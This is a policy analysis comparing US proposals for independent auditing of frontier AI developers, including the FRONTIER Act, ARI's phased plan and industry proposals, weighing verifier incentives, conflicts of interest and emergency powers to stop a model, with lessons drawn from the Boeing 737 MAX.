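Supporters of the bill see several faults in it. King notes that a research company could spend far more than $10 billion and still avoid the top tier because it had little revenue. The bill would also let Commerce raise the compute threshold but not lower it, and King wants Commerce to be able to lower it if training becomes more efficient.

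*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* raises a more practical objection. The bill creates the Under Secretary's post in a single definition. The fees it would charge large developers are meant to cover only the cost of registering them, and the sponsors' summary doesn't mention other funding for the office.

The bill would also take effect slowly. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of Commerce licensing the first one with room for a client. Even if Commerce issued that licence as soon as it finished the rules, the deadline could fall about 18 months after the bill became law.

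### ARI's plan for a gradual transfer

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes starting with government examiners and adding private ones only if enough good ones exist. The plan would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

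Government staff would do all the examinations at first. In the next phase, each developer would also choose an accredited private verifier for each area of risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. In the last phase, private firms would do most of this work, with the developer choosing one verifier and the government assigning another. A large difference between their results would trigger a review.

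The government would move to the next phase in each area only after certifying that enough competent verifiers were available. It would permanently reserve some examinations for its own staff, so that they could repeat a verifier's work and judge its quality. Private firms could check whether a developer followed its safety framework, but the government would always decide whether the framework was good enough. This is the biggest difference from the FRONTIER Act, which would leave that decision to the verifier.

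ARI would pass developers' fees through a fund that the regulator manages, limit how much of a verifier's income could come from any one developer, and require verifiers to rotate. It would also restrict moves between verifiers and the companies they examine. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

ARI's emergency orders would end after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them. This limit protects companies better than the FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional order. Government lawyers seeking an extension would have to prepare a highly technical case in three days, though the order would stay in force for a limited time while the court considered their request.

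The table compares the four plans. It describes the ongoing assessments in the FRONTIER Act, not the simpler compliance audits.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | FRONTIER Act | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | Usually the developer; random assignment is an option | The law gives the main test to CAISI; developers hire auditors | The developer, from a list of licensed verifiers | Government examiners at first; later the developer and the government each choose one |
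| Who pays? | The developer, possibly through a common fund | The government for CAISI; developers for audits | The developer | The government at first; later developers, through a fund the regulator manages |
| What do they assess? | The company's risk report, models and safeguards | Each of the most capable models before release | Whether the company's safety practices are adequate | Models and safety practices, against federal standards |
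| Who can stop a model? | A government agency or a court, depending on the option | Nobody under this plan | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | Named senior officials in an emergency, with a court's approval after 72 hours |
| Who checks the assessor? | The government, through ratings or licences | CAISI certifies technical assessors | Commerce, which can order repeat assessments | Government examiners, who repeat some of the work |

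In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested another arrangement, a standards body funded by the industry. Google would help pay for the body and be subject to its standards. Industry money need not make such a body weak if companies have to pay regardless of what it decides, but the danger is greater if a company can withhold its contribution after an unwelcome finding.

### Which plans have become law

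Illinois is the only US state that has required independent audits of large frontier developers. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and the annual audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act lists SB 315 among the laws targeted by the bill's limits on state regulation. If Congress passed the bill, it could displace the Illinois audits before they begin, though it would also introduce federal audits.

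The bill was still in committee in September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with three Republican and two Democratic sponsors. It had also gone to the science committee. Kelley's (2026) *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a committee to take up the bill that month and add rules on containing models.

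Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported on 15 September that no AI safety bill seemed to have enough support to advance. House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could "self-police". Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had a bill requiring the Energy Department to set up a testing programme for advanced AI. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted to require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar had not yet released their bill.

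Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it. The proposals from Anthropic, OpenAI and ARI are policy papers, so they have no legal force unless legislators adopt them.

### The case for competing private regulators

The idea behind the FRONTIER Act's verifiers predates the bill. King recounts that in 2023 Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. A government would set the goals of regulation, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best way of achieving them.

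Clark and Hadfield treat the 737 MAX as a failure of self-regulation. Boeing's employees had the expertise to examine the aircraft, but their employer stood to gain from their approval. A private regulator could offer similar expertise without being part of the manufacturer. It could also pay more than a government agency and change its methods faster than officials can rewrite rules.

The MAX supports only part of this argument. Separating assessors from Boeing would have made it harder for the company's managers to punish them. But a private regulator could have followed the same FAA guidance on pilots' reactions, and it would still have needed Boeing's internal documents to understand the redesigned software.

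Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a competitive market. Fathom is not a neutral judge of the bill. One of its staff wrote in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that Fathom had developed the verification model a decade earlier. King, who also supports the bill, argues that developers will avoid verifiers with a reputation for being slow or incompetent.

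### Would assessors compete to be lenient?

Developers may also avoid verifiers known to be strict. Suppose an objection delays a release by a month and costs the developer $500 million. A strict verifier objects to one release in five and a lenient one to one in 20. Choosing the lenient verifier would save the developer an average of $75 million per release, which could easily be more than the verifier's fee. A strict verifier would struggle to make up for that with a lower price or faster service.

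Supporters answer that a lenient verifier could lose its licence. This would work well against failures that happen often enough for the government to count. If verifiers supervised delivery robots, for example, officials could compare the accident rates under each one. Catastrophes are much rarer, so a poor verifier might approve models for ten years without one, just as an airliner with a dangerous design can fly safely for a long time.

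The government would therefore have to check the quality of the assessments directly. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary do this by ordering another assessment to see whether it produced the same result. Those checks would be most useful if they were frequent and, unlike the FAA's alternate-week trial with Boeing, unannounced.

The small number of developers makes competition among verifiers harder. If three verifiers shared five clients, at least one would have a single client and would depend on it for all its income from this work. ARI's limit on income from a single developer is meant to prevent that, but a limit of 25%, for instance, would require each verifier to have at least four clients. If each of the five developers hired one verifier, only one verifier could meet that requirement, so it would have no competitors.

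ARI's last phase would enlarge the market because each developer would need two verifiers in every area of risk. With five developers, that creates ten contracts in each area, enough for two firms with five clients each. Verifiers could also earn money from smaller developers or other industries. Even so, only a few firms would probably assess the largest companies, and the government would find it hard to close a firm that several developers relied on.

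Having the regulator assign verifiers deals with leniency more directly than adding more verifiers, because a company can't then reward a lenient firm with more work. Anthropic suggests random assignment, mainly for high-stakes cases, and ARI's proposal would have the government assign half of the verifiers in its last phase. Firms could still compete for accreditation and good ratings from the regulator. This would give them a reason to please the regulator, which is a safer incentive than pleasing the company they assess, if the regulator wants accurate results.

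### Employees acting for the government

None of these plans would copy the FAA's ODA system by authorising an AI developer's employees to make official findings, but all would depend on those employees to do much of the testing and to tell outsiders what they found. Employees can examine a model during training, and they know which results worried their colleagues.

Giving some of an AI company's employees official authority would repeat the main conflict of interest in Boeing's ODA unit. The conflict could be worse at an AI company because employees often own shares whose value depends on successful products. The regulator might also come to rely on these employees so heavily that it couldn't realistically take that authority away.

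Several of the safeguards Congress adopted for Boeing would still be useful for a developer's internal testers. Testers should be able to contact the regulator without asking a manager, and their pay should not be set by the managers responsible for a release. Anthropic would require anonymous channels for concerns and ban retaliation against people who report them in good faith. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, presumably including a developer's own staff, report a serious incident confidentially.

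### Paid outside auditors

An outside auditor's firm may need the developer to renew its contract. This is a weaker form of the conflict inside an ODA, where the reviewers' own employer decides their promotions. The FRONTIER Act would ban auditors who check compliance from having a financial interest in the developer, and would bar developers from tying the auditors' fees to the result. For the verifiers who judge whether safety practices are adequate, the bill leaves most conflict-of-interest rules to Commerce. It would be odd for those rules to be weaker, since the verifiers have the more important job.

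Auditors can also miss whatever the company doesn't show them, as the FAA did with MCAS. The bill would give compliance auditors access to unredacted records but let developers restrict copying and note-taking. United Airlines placed similar limits on FAA inspectors. AI companies have a good reason to protect trade secrets and model weights, but a secure room where auditors could keep their own notes would protect both without making the auditors rely on memory.

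*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper led by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, defines four assurance levels to describe how much an audit can prove. They range from an audit of a particular system over a limited period to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The paper draws on practice in other industries, including aviation. Brundage now runs an institute that promotes this kind of auditing, so he has an interest in its success.

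The levels are useful because "independently audited" could otherwise describe audits of very different depth. For example, a review of only the documents Boeing submitted on MCAS would have proved far less than one that also included its internal simulator results. A law that requires audits should therefore specify what auditors can access as well as how often they visit.

Legal liability could give auditors another reason to be careful, but the FRONTIER Act would remove most of that liability. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, a small firm might refuse to assess a model that could cause billions of dollars in damage. ARI accepts limited protection while government examiners are checking the same risks, but would reduce it once private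 verifiers do most of the assessment. ARI's approach seems better because the protection would shrink as the public came to depend more on verifiers.

### Government testers

Government testers don't need to win contracts from developers. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that government testers could also be faster and more independent than a new private industry, because there are so few companies to examine. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* says that testing for national security risks requires expertise and access that no US state can fully match.

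But a shortage of staff can undermine these advantages, as it did at the FAA offices responsible for Boeing and United. The $100 million a year in the June draft would be a large budget for a new testing centre, but divided among five developers it comes to only $20 million each. A company that barely met the FRONTIER Act's top spending threshold would spend about $3.3 billion a year on AI, more than 160 times as much. CAISI wouldn't need to match that, because checking a safety argument costs less than building a model, but it would need its own experts and enough computing power to repeat important tests.

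OpenAI wants CAISI to have special hiring powers and access to classified computers, which would help. Its plan would also let a developer release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. Customers might then assume that the government had checked the model, so the centre should publish a list of what it had not tested.

Public employees can come under pressure too. FAA staff who dealt with Boeing complained of it, and a government AI tester could face it from politicians who want a national champion to release its model quickly or who dislike a particular company. The FAA must answer its specialists' advice on delegation in writing, and the same rule would suit an AI testing agency. If officials rejected a tester's recommendation, a court or congressional committee could later find out why.

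Government examiners can also miss the same faults as private ones, as happened with the Alaska Airlines jet. ARI's use of two examiners would help only if they chose their tests separately, because two teams that ran the same popular benchmark would probably miss the same danger.

### Using the power to stop a model

A private assessor can provide evidence for stopping a release, but the FRONTIER Act and ARI both reserve the power to order the stop for public officials. This is sensible because an order could cost a company billions of dollars and disrupt hospitals or businesses that use its models. Officials also answer to courts and elected representatives. A private assessor that depended on developers for its income might be reluctant to block a release, and the public would find it hard to remove an assessor that used the power badly.

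Under the FRONTIER Act, the official would be the Secretary of Commerce, whose department also promotes American industry. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but would not need that person's agreement. Court review could correct an unjustified order, but it would help much less if the Secretary ignored a justified warning, because there would be no order to challenge.

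The FAA had the power to ground the 737 MAX after the first crash but let it keep flying despite its own analysts' warning. An AI law could reduce the risk of a similar delay by requiring the Secretary to answer every emergency referral from a verifier within a few days and to explain in writing any decision to leave the model in use.
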